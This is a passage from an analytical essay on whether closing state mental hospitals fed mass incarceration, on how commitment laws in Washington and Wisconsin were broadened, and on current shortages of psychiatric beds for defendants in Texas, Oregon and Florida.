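| New York | 12.1% | 9.3% | 1,037 | 797 |
| California | 9.5% | 15.2% | 1,111 | 1,777 |
| Arizona | 3.9% | 2.2% | 69 | 39 |
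| Texas | 0.3% | 8.4% | 35 | 1,004 |
| Iowa | 7.7% | 16.7% | 71 | 153 |
| Massachusetts | 12.5% | 9.0% | 194 | 139 |
| All six | 7.9% | 10.4% | 2,517 | 3,909 |

The share of former patients among people admitted to prison fell in three states and rose in three. In California and Iowa, the extra former patients could account for nearly all of the growth in prison admissions, but admissions there hardly grew. Texas had the most growth, and former patients could account for at most 16.5 percent of it. Steadman and colleagues found little evidence that deinstitutionalization had added much to the prison population, and they pointed to rising crime and longer sentences.

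The law professor Bernard Harcourt later objected that the six states together had over 50 percent more former patients entering prison than expected. His arithmetic is right, but about 70 percent of the excess comes from Texas, and without Texas the excess is 17 percent. The Texas figure for 1968 is so far below every other state's that gaps in the old records seem a more likely explanation than a 28-fold change. Even with Texas, the 1,392 extra men amount to only about 13 percent of the growth in prison admissions across the six states.

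A hospital record is also an imperfect sign of illness, and the error could go either way. Hospitals were keeping patients for much shorter periods but admitting almost as many men as before, so a growing number of men had been hospitalized at some time. That would raise the share of former patients in prison even if nobody had moved from hospitals to prisons. But the records also leave out anyone who fell ill in the 1970s and was never admitted.

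The researchers also checked the criminal records of 2,376 men entering the mental hospitals and found a much clearer change. The share with at least one earlier arrest rose from 38 percent to 56 percent. Few of these men had ever been in prison, so most had probably spent time in local jails. Steadman and colleagues suspected that jails, which then held about 157,000 people on an average day, were exchanging inmates with the mental hospitals.

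They also suggested an indirect effect that no search of records would detect. The owner of a run-down hotel might evict poor tenants to make room for former patients, who had steadier government checks. If the police then arrested the evicted tenants for sleeping in doorways, closing the hospital would have put people in jail who had never been patients there.

### Why most patients could not have become prisoners

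Hospital patients and prisoners differed in age, race and sex. In Steadman's six states, men who entered mental hospitals in 1968 were 39 years old on average, and men who entered prison were 29. About 82 percent of the new patients were white, compared with 58 percent of the new prisoners. Men made up 96 percent of American prisoners, but women filled a large share of hospital beds. Many patients were also elderly, so hospitals could stop admitting many of the people they had once treated without adding to the prison population.

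The timing of the closures does not fit well with the growth in incarceration either. Public policy professors Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll calculated that 92 percent of the growth in incarceration between 1950 and 2000 came after 1980. By then, state hospitals had lost three-quarters of their patients.

Raphael and Stoll (2013), in *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth*, used these differences to set an upper limit on the effect. They explain the method in slides with the same title (Raphael and Stoll, 2016). They divided the population by sex, race and age, and used the 1980 census to find the share of each group in mental hospitals. They then assumed the most extreme case, in which the hospitals emptied completely by 2000 and every missing patient went to jail or prison.

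Among black men in 1980, no age group had more than 488 people per 100,000 in mental hospitals. By 2000, the rate of confinement had risen by at least 2,124 per 100,000 in every age group, and by 8,776 in the most affected group. Even if all the 1980 patients had gone to prison, they would account for less than a quarter of the rise in any age group, and far less in most.

The same calculation for the whole population uses a rise of 983 inmates per 100,000 people, from 326 in 1980 to 1,309 in 2000.

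| Inmates added for every 100 patients lost | Rate in 2000 without deinstitutionalization | Share of the rise explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,180 | 13% |
| 50 | 1,244 | 7% |
| 25 | 1,277 | 3% |

Deinstitutionalization after 1980 therefore explains at most 13 percent of the growth. But the calculation starts with the hospitals of 1980, so it leaves out people whose hospital beds had disappeared before then. For example, a man with schizophrenia who would have spent his life in a hospital under the practices of 1955 might have lived in a boarding home in the late 1970s and gone to prison in 1990, when sentences were harsher.

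### How many patients did go to prison

Raphael and Stoll used individual census records to estimate how many people moved from mental hospitals to jails and prisons. The census counts people in institutions, and through 1980 it recorded whether they were in a mental hospital or a correctional facility. Raphael and Stoll calculated hospitalization and incarceration rates in 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980 for every combination of state, sex, race and age group, then checked whether incarceration rose most in the groups whose hospitalization fell most.

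Suppose that in one state the hospitalization rate fell by 300 per 100,000 more among white men in their forties than among white men in their twenties. If the older group's incarceration rate then rose by 90 per 100,000 more than the younger group's, after allowing for the usual differences between the groups, the transfer rate would be 90 divided by 300, or 30 percent. A new sentencing law that puts more men of every group in prison does not distort this comparison within a state, but researchers comparing whole states could easily mistake the law's effect for that of closing hospitals.

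Raphael and Stoll found no evidence of a transfer from mental hospitals to jails and prisons between 1950 and 1980 in any demographic group. They did find one between 1980 and 2000, larger for men than for women and largest for white men. It accounts for 4 to 7 percent of the growth in incarceration over those twenty years, or 40,000 to 72,000 inmates. If the hospitals lost 144,000 patients, as in their extreme case, that is roughly 30 to 50 additional inmates for every 100 patients lost.

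The change after 1980 fits Christopher Jencks's argument that hospitals increasingly released people who had nowhere suitable to go. Legislatures also made sentences longer, so the same behavior was more likely to end in prison.

The estimate for 1980 to 2000 is less reliable than the earlier one. After 1980 the public census files no longer separated hospital patients from inmates, so Raphael and Stoll treated everyone in an institution in 2000 as an inmate. This counted about 60,000 mental hospital patients as inmates, a number about as large as the effect they were trying to measure. They considered the error trivial because two million people were in jail or prison. If the remaining patients came from the same groups as the patients of 1980, some of the apparent transfer from hospitals to jails and prisons consists of people who were still in a hospital.

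According to the slides, prison growth may also have reduced the number of hospital patients. A state that has to pay for new prisons may cut its hospital budget, and the police may arrest people who would otherwise have become patients. Either effect would make the estimated transfer from hospitals to prisons too high. The later figures are considerably lower than those in an unpublished paper from 2000, in which Raphael estimated that deinstitutionalization after 1971 had added between 48,000 and 148,000 state prisoners by 1996.

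### Prison growth and sick prisoners

On Raphael and Stoll's figures, it is at least partly true that many of the mentally ill people now behind bars would once have been in a hospital, but it is false that closing the hospitals caused mass incarceration. People who argue about this research often confuse the two claims.

Jails and prisons held an estimated 277,000 people with severe mental illness in 2000. Between 40,000 and 72,000 of them, or 14 to 26 percent, would have been hospital patients under the practices of 1980. In the extreme case, the share would be about half. Because most of the new inmates were not severely ill, those who would have been patients account for a small part of prison growth but a large part of the mentally ill prison population.

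The figures also imply that three-quarters or more of the severely ill inmates would not have been in a hospital in 1980. Most were probably incarcerated for the same reasons as other inmates, including drug laws and long sentences. Reopening the hospital beds that closed after 1980 would not have kept them out of prison, but shorter sentences might have. Someone concerned mainly with the size of the prison population can reasonably ignore hospital beds, but a bed could matter a great deal to a family whose son keeps getting arrested while psychotic.

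### Beds and arrests

A one-day census undercounts people who pass through jail quickly. A man jailed for a week six times a year has about a one-in-nine chance of being there on census day. Studies of arrests can pick up some of what the prison figures miss.

In his comparison of 81 cities, Fred Markowitz also found less crime and fewer arrests where public hospitals had more capacity. He found no such relationship for beds in private and general hospitals, possibly because public hospitals took people without insurance and kept them longer. The doubts about his findings on homelessness apply here too.

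A 2013 study by Jangho Yoon and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect. It followed adults with serious mental illness in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, during the mid-1990s. When the supply of psychiatric beds shrank, these people became more likely to go to jail on minor charges. Differences between cities cannot explain this result, because everyone lived in the same county, but other changes there at the same time could.

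Abramson's account would also predict minor charges. A study of more than 25,000 adults with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder in Connecticut found that only 10 percent of their arrests were for violent crimes. Most were for miscellaneous minor offenses, which usually lead to jail rather than prison, if they lead to incarceration at all. The evidence that a lack of beds sends people to jail is therefore better than the evidence that it sends them to prison, though Yoon's county and Markowitz's cities are a weak basis for a national estimate.

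### Harcourt on total confinement

Criminologists had been unable to explain why imprisonment seemed to reduce violent crime after 1991 but not before. The imprisonment rate more than tripled between 1973 and 1991, yet crime did not fall as they expected. In *An Institutionalization Effect*, Harcourt (2011) argued that they had left out people in mental hospitals. Between 1936 and 1963, hospitals and prisons together held more than 700 of every 100,000 adults, with a peak of 760 in 1955. Hospitals were emptying as prisons filled in the 1970s, so the total number of people confined did not rise as the prison population did.

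He collected prison and mental hospital rates for the 50 states from 1934 to 2001 and compared them with homicide rates, allowing for factors such as the economy and the share of young people. Neither the prison rate nor the hospital rate predicted homicide by itself, but the two combined did. When total confinement in a state went up, homicide tended to go down.

Harcourt suggested that confinement may have lowered the homicide rate partly by keeping likely victims off the streets. People with mental illness are far more likely than others to be victims of violence, and so are people with criminal records. The finding therefore does not prove that mental patients are killers.

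But his measure leaves out nursing homes. The elderly patients who moved there count as released, although they were still in institutions and were unlikely to kill anyone or be murdered. Some of the apparent effect may therefore reflect other changes of the 1960s that he did not control for.

In *Reducing Mass Incarceration* (2011), Harcourt also asked what the emptying of the hospitals could teach people who want to empty the prisons. He was encouraged that the country had met President Kennedy's goal of halving the number of patients. He attributed the decline to new drugs, federal money and a shift in public opinion, and looked for equivalents that might reduce imprisonment.

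He warned that prisoners might merely move to other bad institutions, and that those who remained might be even more disproportionately black and Hispanic. The hospitals had shown signs of both problems. In Steadman's six states, the white share of men entering mental hospitals fell from 82 percent to 68 percent in ten years.

### Lain's case for a connection

The law professor Corinna Lain thinks historians of mass incarceration have paid too little attention to the hospitals. *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions* (Lain, 2024) replies to a book by Jeffrey Bellin, a former prosecutor who blames mass incarceration on longer sentences and on the spread of criminal law to conduct, such as drug use, that had seldom led to prison before. Lain agrees but adds a third cause. States discharged people with severe mental illness without paying for the community services meant to look after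 them, and many of these people ended up on the street and then in jail.

She does not claim that this was the main cause of prison growth, or that discharging patients was wrong in itself, so her argument is compatible with Raphael and Stoll's numbers. She goes further than they do, suggesting that the sight of disturbed people on the streets fed the public's fear of crime, and that this fear helped produce harsher laws for everyone. If she is right, the closures also put people in prison who had never been ill, and a study that traces where patients went would not count them.

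That part of the argument is plausible but very hard to test, because crime itself was rising steeply. In Steadman's six states, the rate of serious reported crime more than doubled between 1968 and 1978, which would have frightened voters whatever happened to the hospitals.

### How many people behind bars are mentally ill

Published estimates of mental illness among prisoners range from about 4 percent to more than 40 percent, mostly because researchers count different things. The best recent American figures for prisons come from *Mental disorders and criminal legal involvement* (Swanson, Stenger and colleagues, 2025). Trained clinicians interviewed 321 people in 22 prisons between 2020 and 2022, and thousands of people elsewhere, using the same diagnostic questions.

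| Disorder | In prison | No contact with the criminal justice system in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders (ever) | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Bipolar I disorder (past year) | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Major depression (past year) | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (past year) | 9.2% | 3.7% |
| Any of six disorders | 41.8% | 24.4% |

The figure of 41.8 percent includes anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and few people with those conditions would have spent years in a state hospital. The figure for schizophrenia is more relevant, but it is based on only 21 prisoners, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2.7 to 14 percent. More than half of the prisons the researchers approached refused to take part.

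International figures are somewhat lower. *Prevalence of severe mental illness among people in prison across 43 countries* (Emilian, Al-Juffali and Fazel, 2025) pooled 131 publications covering 58,838 prisoners and found psychosis in 4.1 percent and depression in 12.8 percent. It counted only people who had been ill recently, whereas Swanson's team counted anyone who had ever met the criteria for schizophrenia, so the two results are closer than they look.

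The figures for jails are older. A federal survey from 2011–12 found serious psychological distress in 26 percent of jail inmates and 14 percent of prisoners. The survey asked about feelings such as hopelessness over the past month, and someone just arrested may feel hopeless without having a mental illness. In 2009 Steadman and other colleagues published a better study, based on clinical interviews in five jails in Maryland and New York. They found serious mental illness in 14.5 percent of the men and 31 percent of the women.

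Writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Eide (2024) estimated that jails and prisons held about 317,000 people with serious mental illness in 2022. He assumed the Treatment Advocacy Center's rates of 20 percent for jails and 15 percent for prisons. These rates are plausible if they include severe depression. Based on Swanson's numbers, the prison rate would be at most 10 percent if it included only schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

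If 6.3 percent of American prisoners have had schizophrenia or a related disorder, prisons hold about 70,000 such people, nearly twice the number of patients of all kinds in state hospitals. At the international rate of 3.6 percent, the number would be about 40,000, still slightly more than in the hospitals. Neither figure includes jails, which held 667,700 people on an average day in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Jail Inmates in 2024* (2026). Some jail inmates are defendants waiting for a state hospital bed.

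When Sawyer (2026) charted psychological distress in jails and prisons for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, the latest national jail data were from 2011–12. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has since prepared a new survey of jail inmates and plans to publish findings on their mental health and treatment, so better data may be available soon.

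## States broaden commitment again, 1979 to 2010

Some legislatures began to loosen the strict commitment laws of the 1970s soon after they took effect. In 1973 Washington State limited commitment to people who were gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm, and in 1979 it widened both grounds. Wisconsin, where *Lessard* began, made its boldest change in the 1990s. Both states kept the hearings, lawyers and time limits that patients had gained, but changed what the government had to prove to commit someone.

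### Washington's 1979 law

Under Washington's 1973 law, a person was gravely disabled only if a mental disorder left him in danger of serious physical harm from failing to meet his essential needs. According to Durham and Carr's *Use of Summons in Involuntary Civil Commitment* (1985), families and mental health workers often tried and failed to get people committed under this test. Then a man whom a state hospital had refused to admit as a voluntary patient was charged with a well-publicized murder. In *The impact of public policy and publicity on admissions to state mental health hospitals* (1986), Pierce, Durham and Fisher think the case very likely helped bring about the new law.

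The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Illness-Commitment, Treatment Procedure* (1979) added a second kind of grave disability, covering people who showed "severe deterioration in routine functioning", with repeated and escalating loss of control over their thinking or actions, and who were not getting essential care. A man who has stopped taking his medication, shouts at voices and no longer opens his mail could qualify before he is in physical danger. The act also counted serious damage to other people's property as harm, and it let spouses testify, though a court could not force them to.

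The property clause mattered little. Durham and Carr examined detentions in the counties around Seattle and Tacoma between 1977 and 1981 and found it cited in only 1.9 percent, while loss of cognitive or volitional control was cited in about 14 percent. Neither ground existed before 1979, so both shares must have been somewhat higher after the law changed.

### More commitments, too few beds

Mary Durham, a health researcher in Seattle, compared the two years before the change with the two years after. In *Implications of Need-for-Treatment Laws* (1985), she found that commitments rose substantially and were more often based on grave disability, even when the patient had been violent. Pierce, Durham and Fisher (1985) reported in *The impact of broadened civil commitment standards on admissions to state mental hospitals* that voluntary admissions fell, but by less than commitments rose.

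Hospitals could absorb such an increase in only a few ways, because a hospital's average daily number of patients equals its yearly admissions times the average stay in days, divided by 365. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, all full, and patients stay 36.5 days on average. It can admit 1,000 people a year, say 600 voluntary patients and 400 committed ones. If a new law raises commitments to 700, the hospital can cut voluntary admissions to 300, shorten the average stay to about 28 days, or house 130 patients in space for 100.

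One of Washington's two state hospitals phased out voluntary admissions about as fast as commitments rose. The other, Western State Hospital near Tacoma, was overcrowded by 1980 and began limiting admissions to 90 percent of its capacity. Durham and Carr found that voluntary patients almost disappeared from the state hospital system. Some people who had once signed themselves in now came back under court orders.

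This was an odd result for a law that followed the murder. The hospital had turned away a man who wanted to be admitted, so a wider power to commit people who refused care would not obviously have helped him. After 1979, someone in his position was even less likely to be admitted voluntarily.

County officials went to court when Western State Hospital turned people away. One night in June 1981, a former patient turned on all the gas outlets on her stove and refused to leave her apartment, and the fire department evacuated the building. The hospital offered to put her on a waiting list. The county's evaluator drove to a judge's house for an order to admit her, and at about 2:30 in the morning a doctor moved another patient to free a bed.

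Rosellini (1982) wrote for a unanimous Washington Supreme Court in *Pierce County Office of Involuntary Commitment v. Western State Hospital* that the hospital had to accept everyone the evaluators brought, even when its 52-bed evaluation unit was full. He reasoned that delayed and inadequate treatment "must surely be better than no treatment at all", and that only the legislature could pay for more beds. In 2014 the court described the state's commitment system as "regularly overwhelmed" since 1979.

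Opponents of similar laws elsewhere cited the Washington figures to predict a surge in inappropriate commitments, according to *Need-for-treatment criteria for involuntary civil commitment*, a 1992 study. Commitments in Washington did surge, but the evidence that they were inappropriate is weaker, because Pierce and his colleagues found that the type of patient in the state hospitals had hardly changed. The law seems to have brought in more people like those already there and changed the legal status of others.

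The jump also counts against the strongest version of Paul Appelbaum's argument that judges and doctors set commitment laws aside when the laws conflict with common sense. If officials in Washington had been ignoring the strict criteria of 1973, loosening them should have made little difference. His argument better fits what happened to one of the state's safeguards. In 1982 the state supreme court ruled that evaluators needed a judge's approval before summoning someone to a hospital in a non-emergency case. Evaluators could still detain people in emergencies for 72 hours without a judge's approval, and they decided what counted as an emergency. Durham and Carr expected them to give up the summons and call more cases emergencies, and local staff said evaluators were already doing so.

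### Publicized killings

In the county where the Washington murder took place, involuntary admissions rose a year before the law changed, so either families were asking for help more often or evaluators and judges had become more wary of releasing someone by mistake. Some of the increase after the 1979 law may therefore also have been due to the murder. But commitments rose throughout the state once the law took effect, so it probably had a large effect of its own.

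Other killings led to laws on outpatient commitment, which means a court order to follow a treatment plan while living outside the hospital. In January 1999 Andrew Goldstein, a man with schizophrenia, killed Kendra Webdale by pushing her in front of a New York subway train. Like the man in Washington, he had repeatedly sought treatment. New York passed Kendra's Law that August, and California followed in 2002 with Laura's Law, named after Laura Wilcox, a 19-year-old whom a patient had shot dead at the clinic where she worked. New York also paid for new services, which was sensible but makes it hard to tell how much the court orders themselves achieved.

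The idea was older than these cases. Schwartz and Costanzo (1987), in *Compelling Treatment in the Community*, counted six states that had recently authorized outpatient commitment under looser standards than those for hospitals. They thought the loosening was inevitable because neighborhood clinics would not welcome people whom a court had just found dangerous. Under the old standard, states would have hardly anyone to commit to outpatient treatment, so the orders would have to reach people who were not yet dangerous. They are right that such laws extend the state's power to more people. Whether that is bad depends on what the orders replace, since a patient who would otherwise go back to the hospital every few months may prefer a clinic.

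The harshest laws concerned sex offenders. In 1989 Earl Shriner attacked a young boy in Tacoma, two years after state officials had tried and failed to have him committed. Protesters gathered at the capitol, the governor appointed a task force, and in 1990 Washington allowed courts to confine some sex offenders indefinitely after they had served their sentences. In the subtitle of *Washington's Sexually Violent Predator Law*, John La Fond, a law professor in the state, called the measure a "deliberate misuse" of therapeutic powers for social control. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1994, and its supreme court later relied on its sex-offender rulings in the case of a man who had stopped taking his medication.

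### Wisconsin's fifth standard

By the 1990s Wisconsin's statute defined dangerousness in four ways, all of which required a risk of physical harm. A court could commit a mentally ill person who had recently threatened or attempted suicide or serious self-harm, or who had recently been violent or made others reasonably fear violence through an overt act, attempt or threat. It could also commit someone whose recent behavior showed judgment so impaired that physical injury was likely, or someone who could not meet basic needs, if death or serious physical harm would "imminently ensue". The state medical society and the Alliance for the Mentally Ill, a group of patients' relatives, wanted a law for people who repeatedly stopped their medication and deteriorated but did not yet meet any of these definitions. In 1995 the legislature added a fifth definition.

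The case that tested the fifth definition of dangerousness concerned a Milwaukee man with schizophrenia, known in court as Dennis H. He had once stopped his medication, lost weight quickly, become dehydrated and gone to the hospital in critical condition with kidney failure. In June 2000 his father, psychiatrist and case manager saw the same behavior again and petitioned for his commitment. Two doctors testified, and the court found that none of the four older definitions applied. A jury found him dangerous under the fifth, and the judge committed him for six months.

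The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *In re the Commitment of Dennis H* (2002) lists five elements that the state must prove under this standard:

1. The person is mentally ill.
2. Because of the illness, he cannot make an informed choice about treatment, even after someone has explained its advantages, its disadvantages and the alternatives.
3. His treatment history and his recent acts or omissions both show a substantial probability that he needs care to prevent further disability or deterioration.
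4. There is a substantial probability that, without treatment, he will lack services necessary for his health or safety.
5. There is also a substantial probability that, without treatment, he will suffer severe mental, emotional or physical harm, and that this will cost him either the ability to function independently in the community or control over his thoughts or actions.

The standard does not apply if reasonable care is available in the community and the person will probably use it. Food and a bed supplied by a relative do not count as reasonable care. The legislature also limited the initial hospital stay to 30 days, so most of a six-month commitment takes place outside the hospital.

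| | *Lessard*, 1972 and 1974 | Wisconsin's fifth standard |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | A recent act, attempt or threat of substantial harm | Treatment history, together with recent acts or omissions |
| Harm | Substantial harm to oneself or others | Severe mental, emotional or physical harm to oneself, with loss of independence or self-control |
| Timing | Immediate or imminent | No limit |
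| Ability to decide about treatment | No separate test | The person must lack it |
| Alternatives | Proof that none would do | No commitment if the person will probably use reasonable care outside |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence |

Justice Diane Sykes, writing for the court, did not mention *Lessard*. As a federal trial court decision, it could not bind her, and the U.S. Supreme Court had never required imminent physical danger. She relied on the footnote in *Donaldson* about people who are helpless to avoid "the hazards of freedom". A person who cannot weigh whether to accept treatment and will predictably collapse without it fits that description. She rejected the claim that the standard allowed commitment for mere emotional distress, because the harm had to threaten the person's health or safety and end in a loss of function. She also thought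 it reasonable to treat people who cannot make an informed choice differently from people who can.

Sprecher thought judges should demand proof of something a witness had seen, because psychiatric diagnoses were loose and forecasts were poor. Sykes thought scientific uncertainty was a reason for judges to leave the definition of danger to the legislature. She noted that outside groups had cited research on both sides, and she did not decide which side was right. Anyone challenging the statute also had to prove it unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt, the same standard Sprecher had required the state to meet before it could commit Alberta Lessard.

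The fifth standard is in some ways closer to *Lessard* than the table suggests. Its second element makes a test out of the exception that Sprecher had left undeveloped, for people whose illness prevents them from deciding about care. The treatment history also partly serves the purpose of the overt act, because it gives the court more than a diagnosis to rely on. A man who has gone into kidney failure after stopping his medication is much more likely than the average patient to do so again. The rule might have helped the jailed Milwaukee man whose case the court dismissed in 1981, because medication had worked for him before. It would do little for a student who has just fallen ill, because someone in a first episode has no treatment history.

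Sykes also predicted that early treatment would reduce the total time patients spent in institutions. This is plausible, but she gave no figures. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but wrote that the standard came "perilously close" to upsetting the balance between care and liberty. She would uphold it only as long as courts required significant evidence and the patient received treatment. Her second condition resembles the reasoning in *Rouse v. Cameron* that treatment justified confinement.

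*Mental Health Commitment* (2002), a note by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, whose office had represented Dennis H., called Sykes's reliance on the sex offender cases a bad omen for ordinary patients. The worry was reasonable, because judges in those cases had deferred to the legislature about men with serious criminal records, and now they did the same for a man who had mainly endangered himself.

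### Olmstead v. L.C.

During the years when Wisconsin was making commitment easier, a federal case made it harder for states to keep patients in hospitals. Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson had mental illnesses and intellectual disabilities, and had entered a state hospital in Atlanta as voluntary patients. Their doctors eventually decided that each could live in the community with support, but Georgia kept them in the hospital because it had not arranged places for them. They sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which forbids public agencies to discriminate against disabled people.

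In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that keeping people in an institution without justification is discrimination. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that needless isolation suggests that disabled people are unfit for ordinary life and deprives them of work, family and friends. She added that disabled people had to give up those things to get medical care, while people without such disabilities did not. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that discrimination means treating one group worse than another, and that the women who sued had not shown that Georgia gave anyone else the community care they wanted.

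A state must offer a community placement when its own professionals consider it appropriate, the patient does not object, and the state can reasonably provide it, given its resources and the needs of other disabled people. The state can defend itself by showing that it has a working plan and a waiting list that moves at a reasonable pace. This duty went further than *Lake v. Cameron*, which had required only a search for alternatives. But the allowance for resources left states considerable room to delay.

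*Olmstead* did not change the grounds for commitment. A state could obey both the ruling and a law like Wisconsin's by treating people early and releasing them promptly to decent services, but it could also use the ruling as an excuse to close wards. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in a separate opinion that it would be tragic if fear of lawsuits drove states to move patients into places with too little care. In the 1970s, discharged patients had already gone to boarding homes with too little care.

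### Public mood or state budgets

In *Back to the Asylum*, La Fond and Durham (1992) explained many of these changes by arguing that mental health law swings with the public mood. In a "Liberal era" from 1960 to 1980, Americans favored civil liberties, and the law made it hard to commit people and easier for mentally ill offenders to escape punishment. In a "Neoconservative era" from 1980 on, rising crime and homelessness led the public to demand security, and the law reversed on both points. Psychiatrists still describe the law as swinging, as in the title *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment*.

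Changes to the insanity defense support the mood theory. In 1982 a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, by reason of insanity, and within a few years Congress and many states had narrowed the defense. Commitment law fits the theory less well. Washington broadened its commitment law in 1979, before the second era had begun. As governor of California, Reagan had signed the 1967 statute that became a model for restricting commitment, and Congress passed the disability law behind *Olmstead* midway through the supposedly conservative years. The theory can accommodate such exceptions, but it explains little unless someone measures the public mood separately from the laws.

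Its larger problem is that patients did not return to the state hospitals. Although many states had made commitment easier since 1980, state hospitals had only about 43,000 beds by 2010, according to the Treatment Advocacy Center, about a third of the number of patients they had held in 1980. On the rival account, the reason was money. The IMD exclusion still gave states a reason to keep working-age adults out of their hospitals, whatever the commitment criteria were. A governor short of money could close a ward the same year the legislature broadened those criteria. In Washington State, The Daily Herald's *'Psychiatric boarding' illegal, state high court rules* blamed the shortage of beds on a series of budget cuts.

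La Fond and Durham could reply that the demand for security did fill prisons. That seems right about the public mood, but it also shows that the public was willing to pay for cells and not for hospital beds. The budget account therefore better explains how many people the hospitals held, but it cannot explain why commitments jumped in Washington after 1979, when the state had added few beds. The commitment criteria helped determine who got a bed, and voluntary patients lost their beds.

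Later figures from Washington show a similar pattern. The legislature revised its commitment law about a dozen times after 1973, often to make judges and evaluators give more weight to a person's history. Yet initial detentions barely changed, from 6,751 in 2002 to 6,833 in 2009, according to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Inpatient Psychiatric Capacity in Washington State* (2011). The share of investigations that ended in detention rose from 28 to 37 percent, but the number of investigations fell. The institute warns that these records probably miss many cases, so they offer only rough support.

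In 2010 the legislature widened the law again. It required evaluators to consider information from relatives and other credible witnesses, and let them count symptoms that did not justify detention by themselves but had previously led to violence or collapse. This time the legislature delayed the change until 2012 and asked the institute how many beds it would require. Evaluators reported on 388 investigations from one week in November 2010. They had detained 30 percent of the people and said they might have detained another 23 percent under the new rules. The institute treated that as an upper limit, because the evaluators did not have to defend hypothetical detentions in court, and estimated that the state would need between 42 and 168 more beds. Already, during the survey week, one in five of the people admitted went to an emergency room or an ordinary hospital bed because no psychiatric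 bed was free.

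## Wider commitment powers and too few beds, 2010 to 2026

State hospitals held 36,542 patients at the start of 2025, or about 11 for every 100,000 Americans, compared with about 337 in 1955. Forensic patients, whom criminal courts send to the hospital, now fill more than half of the beds (52 percent in 2023, according to the Treatment Advocacy Center). Several states have made civil commitment easier since 2010, but there is often no state hospital bed for a person committed under the new laws.

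### Why defendants come first

Many forensic patients are defendants who are too ill to stand trial. A court may not try someone who cannot understand the charges or help his lawyer, so it orders "competency restoration", which usually means medication and some teaching about how a trial works. The treatment aims only to make the defendant fit for trial, and once he is fit, he goes back to face the charge. In *Jackson v. Indiana*, decided four months before *Lessard*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the nature and length of such a defendant's confinement must be reasonably related to its purpose.

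A defendant who waits in jail for a hospital bed can therefore argue that the delay violates his rights, and a federal judge can fine the state for it. Civil patients rarely have a comparable deadline. They wait in general hospitals, in emergency rooms or at home. An administrator with one free bed will usually give it to the defendant, even if the civil patient is sicker. The Oregon State Hospital (2025) acknowledges in its rules for urgent admissions that it must balance civil patients' needs against its legal duties to forensic patients.

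According to figures presented to the Oregon Legislature, restoration patients made up 56 percent of the hospital's population, and people whom courts had found guilty except for insanity made up another 32 percent. Ordinary civil patients accounted for 6 percent, and the remaining 6 percent were under a special civil order for "extremely dangerous" people. Willamette Week's *A New Study Provides National Context for Oregon’s Shortage of Psychiatric Beds* (2024) reported that Arkansas, Maryland and Missouri had no state beds for civil patients.

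The shortage can make itself worse. A psychotic man who cannot get a civil bed may be arrested, as Abramson saw in California, and then return as a forensic patient, taking a bed that a civil patient needed. According to a 2025 bill in the Oregon Legislature, the demand for competency restoration caused the lack of civil beds. Hansen and colleagues also link it to the long fall in Oregon's commitment rate, which was down to 9.2 per 100,000 people by 2020.

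The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Florida's forensic commitments rose 74 percent after 2020 while the number of treatment beds stayed at 3,000. Hundreds of defendants there were waiting in jail longer than state law allows.

| State | Longest jail wait allowed | Recent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 7 days | 2.3 days on average, end of August 2026 |
| Florida | 15 days | Hundreds of people over the limit, 2025 |
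| Texas | 21 days, by 2030 | More than five months on average, June 2026 |

### Texas: 21 days

About eleven years ago, Tracy McClain called 911 because she thought her son, JohnRobert Holmes, might hurt himself. She hoped the police would take him to a hospital. He ran when they tried to detain him for an evaluation, so they took him to jail, charged him with interfering with public duties and released him the same day. The Texas Tribune reports that police have arrested him ten times since. Three times, a court found him unfit for trial on a trespassing charge and ordered treatment. Each time he spent 180 days in jail, the maximum sentence for the offense, and left before a hospital bed opened.

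Texans call this "timing out". As a result, people charged with serious crimes are more likely to reach a hospital than people charged with minor ones, because they stay in jail long enough to get to the front of the line. McClain says someone told her that her son would probably get a bed if he committed a felony.

In June 2026, 1,626 people were waiting for admission to Texas state hospitals, almost as many as the 1,663 forensic patients who received treatment there that month. The average wait was seven months for a maximum-security bed and more than five months for other beds. Forensic patients already had about 70 percent of the state's 3,600 beds.

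Disability Rights Texas, a legal advocacy group, had sued over these delays in 2016. The case took almost ten years to reach trial. An appeals court threw out the first class certification in 2018, and the plaintiffs did not win another until 2022, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Ward v. Young*. In July 2026 U.S. District Judge David Ezra ruled that the waits were unconstitutional. He ordered the state to admit each defendant within 21 days of receiving the commitment order and gave it four years to comply. Applying the test from *Jackson*, he wrote that longer waits "destroy the reasonable relation" between confinement and its purpose (quoted in KTTZ, 2026). The court also found that the delays had caused psychiatric deterioration, malnourishment, self-harm and deaths, according to Disability Rights Texas' *Federal Court Declares Texas’ Prolonged Jail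 Waits for Competency Restoration Unconstitutional* (2026).

The number of people waiting equals the number who join the list each day times the average wait in days. With 1,626 people waiting about 170 days each, between nine and ten join per day. At that rate, a 21-day wait would mean a list of about 200 people. Shortening the list by about 1,400 people would take fewer than 1,400 extra beds, because each bed serves several patients a year, but Texas would also need beds for people like Holmes, who now leave the list without treatment. The state expects to add 175 beds in 2027 and to replace or convert 540 others.

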